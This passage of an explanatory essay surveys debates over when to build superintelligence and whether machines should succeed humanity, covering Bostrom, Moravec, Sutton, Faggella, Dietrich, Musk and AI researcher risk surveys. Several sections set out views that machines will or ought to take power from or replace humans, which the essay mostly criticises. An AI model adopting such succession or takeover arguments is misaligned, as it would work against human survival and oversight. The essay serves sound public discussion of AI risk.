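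One comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the paper a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom's models count only each person's own years of life, but many parents would rather die at 80 than gamble their children's lives for a chance of living to 1,400. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's argument is meant to appeal to older people like Häggström, so the dispute is largely about how high the risk is and how fast research can reduce it.

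### Narrower systems

People might get most of the benefits without building a successor. The antibiotics and the weather forecasts came from systems that do one kind of work and cannot make their own plans. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for developing powerful tools while refusing to build machines that combine high intelligence, generality and independence.

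Bostrom accepts part of this. If people became confident that specialised AI or ordinary medicine would reduce the decline of ageing by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of us could still expect to be alive. That wait would cause no more deaths than a delay of under ten years would now.

Narrow systems would help less with tasks that cut across many subjects, such as preventing a war. Some are also dangerous, as the redesigned toxins show. Companies also have a strong incentive to make their tools more general, because one system that does many jobs is easier to sell.

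The other main objection to haste is that people who wait ten years and regret it can still launch a superintelligence, whereas extinction is permanent. This is correct for the species, but not for those who die in the meantime. Bostrom adds that waiting is also dangerous if nearly human-level systems have already spread, because they might help people make weapons or start a war. He thinks even Soares and Yudkowsky, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If so, they disagree with him about how long to wait and how to prepare.

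### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec gave the classic account of machines as descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to support people for a time and then go their own way, while humans faded away like elderly parents. He also thought people might join the robots. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that does the same work, checks with the patient that she notices no difference, and removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this until her whole mind runs on a computer. Moravec argued that she survives the operation because a person is a pattern and not a particular body. If he is wrong, the operation kills her and leaves a copy that believes she survived.

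Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. He gave his reasons in an interview in 2025:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity or decides how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

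Sutton therefore thinks people can only choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. The first and last steps of his argument are the weakest. Governments can cooperate without a common ruler, as they did when they agreed to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The last step assumes that intelligence brings power, but the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro did not show this. Even if succession were certain, it would not follow that it is good.

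Dan Faggella accepts that some successors would be terrible. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He looks mainly for consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers, and he opposes racing to build a successor before anyone understands these traits. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, though, and machines trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any. If people handed over the world to a machine they wrongly believed was conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

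Some people want a successor because they think badly of humans. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), argued that humans are wiping out other species and that evolution built much of our cruelty into us, so education will not remove it. He thought art and science were worth preserving, and that if engineers could put the best of humanity into machines and leave out the rest, people ought to do so and then let humanity die out.

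Dietrich considered the objection that such machines would receive science as a gift, without the wonder and mystery that led people to it, and so might never create anything. He replied that the problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness is so hard to explain, would puzzle them as much as they puzzle us, and that puzzlement can turn into wonder. The more serious problem is that his plan requires people to have already solved alignment. Engineers who could reliably build machines with only good aims could use them to protect other species and restrain human cruelty, and humanity would not have to die out. He also does not explain why anyone who objects to extinction should have to take part.

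Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing in Arab News, hopes that nobody will need to choose the good parts, because a superintelligence might find domination inefficient and cooperation wiser. His evidence is his impression that the cleverest people he meets are also among the kindest. He admits that nobody has observed intelligence at that scale.

Torres objects that the debate about artificial heirs distracts from people who want to replace humanity in other ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not seem to want independent machines to take over, but Torres reports that he thinks people will survive superintelligence only by merging with it. Altman would see this as a rescue, but Torres doubts that transformed people would keep ordinary ones around, and so sees merging as another route to human extinction. A coexistence that protected ordinary people is conceivable, but it would need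 rules that the more powerful beings had a reason to keep.

### Humans as a backup

Elon Musk has given conflicting answers about whether humans need to survive. Early in 2026 he seemed content as long as the machines were conscious and intelligent, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. In October he was describing humans as a "biological bootloader", but in a Tablet magazine podcast released in December he declined to reduce them to that role. He reasoned that digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable, whereas humans have shown that they can last on Earth, so people are a safety net for civilisation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) describes the same idea as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence.

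According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), Musk also said that Google co-founder Larry Page had accused him of discriminating in favour of his own species, and that this quarrel led him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

His idea of a safety net makes sense if humans and machines are vulnerable to different dangers. If each had a 10% chance of being wiped out over some period, and the causes were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But if the most likely disaster for humans is an attack by the machines, humans are a poor backup. Humans would also have to be able to run a civilisation alone. In Henrich's model, a skill decays when too few people learn it, so people who had left science to machines for a few generations might no longer be able to take over.

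The argument also gives machines a reason to keep people only while people are the best backup available. Machines could instead build other machines with quite different designs as backups.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts conducted the newest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and that 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers.

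The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about half of the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

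These estimates cover more than extinction, since a future in which people lived comfortably under permanent machine rule might also count. The wording of the questions can also make a large difference. The same researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less than they used to.

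Many respondents to the 2023 survey were both hopeful and fearful. 68% thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

A smaller poll by Cybernews in October 2026 asked 103 researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected it to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The last figure is the share of researchers who expected an extremely bad result, while the 10% in the larger AI Impacts survey is the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.
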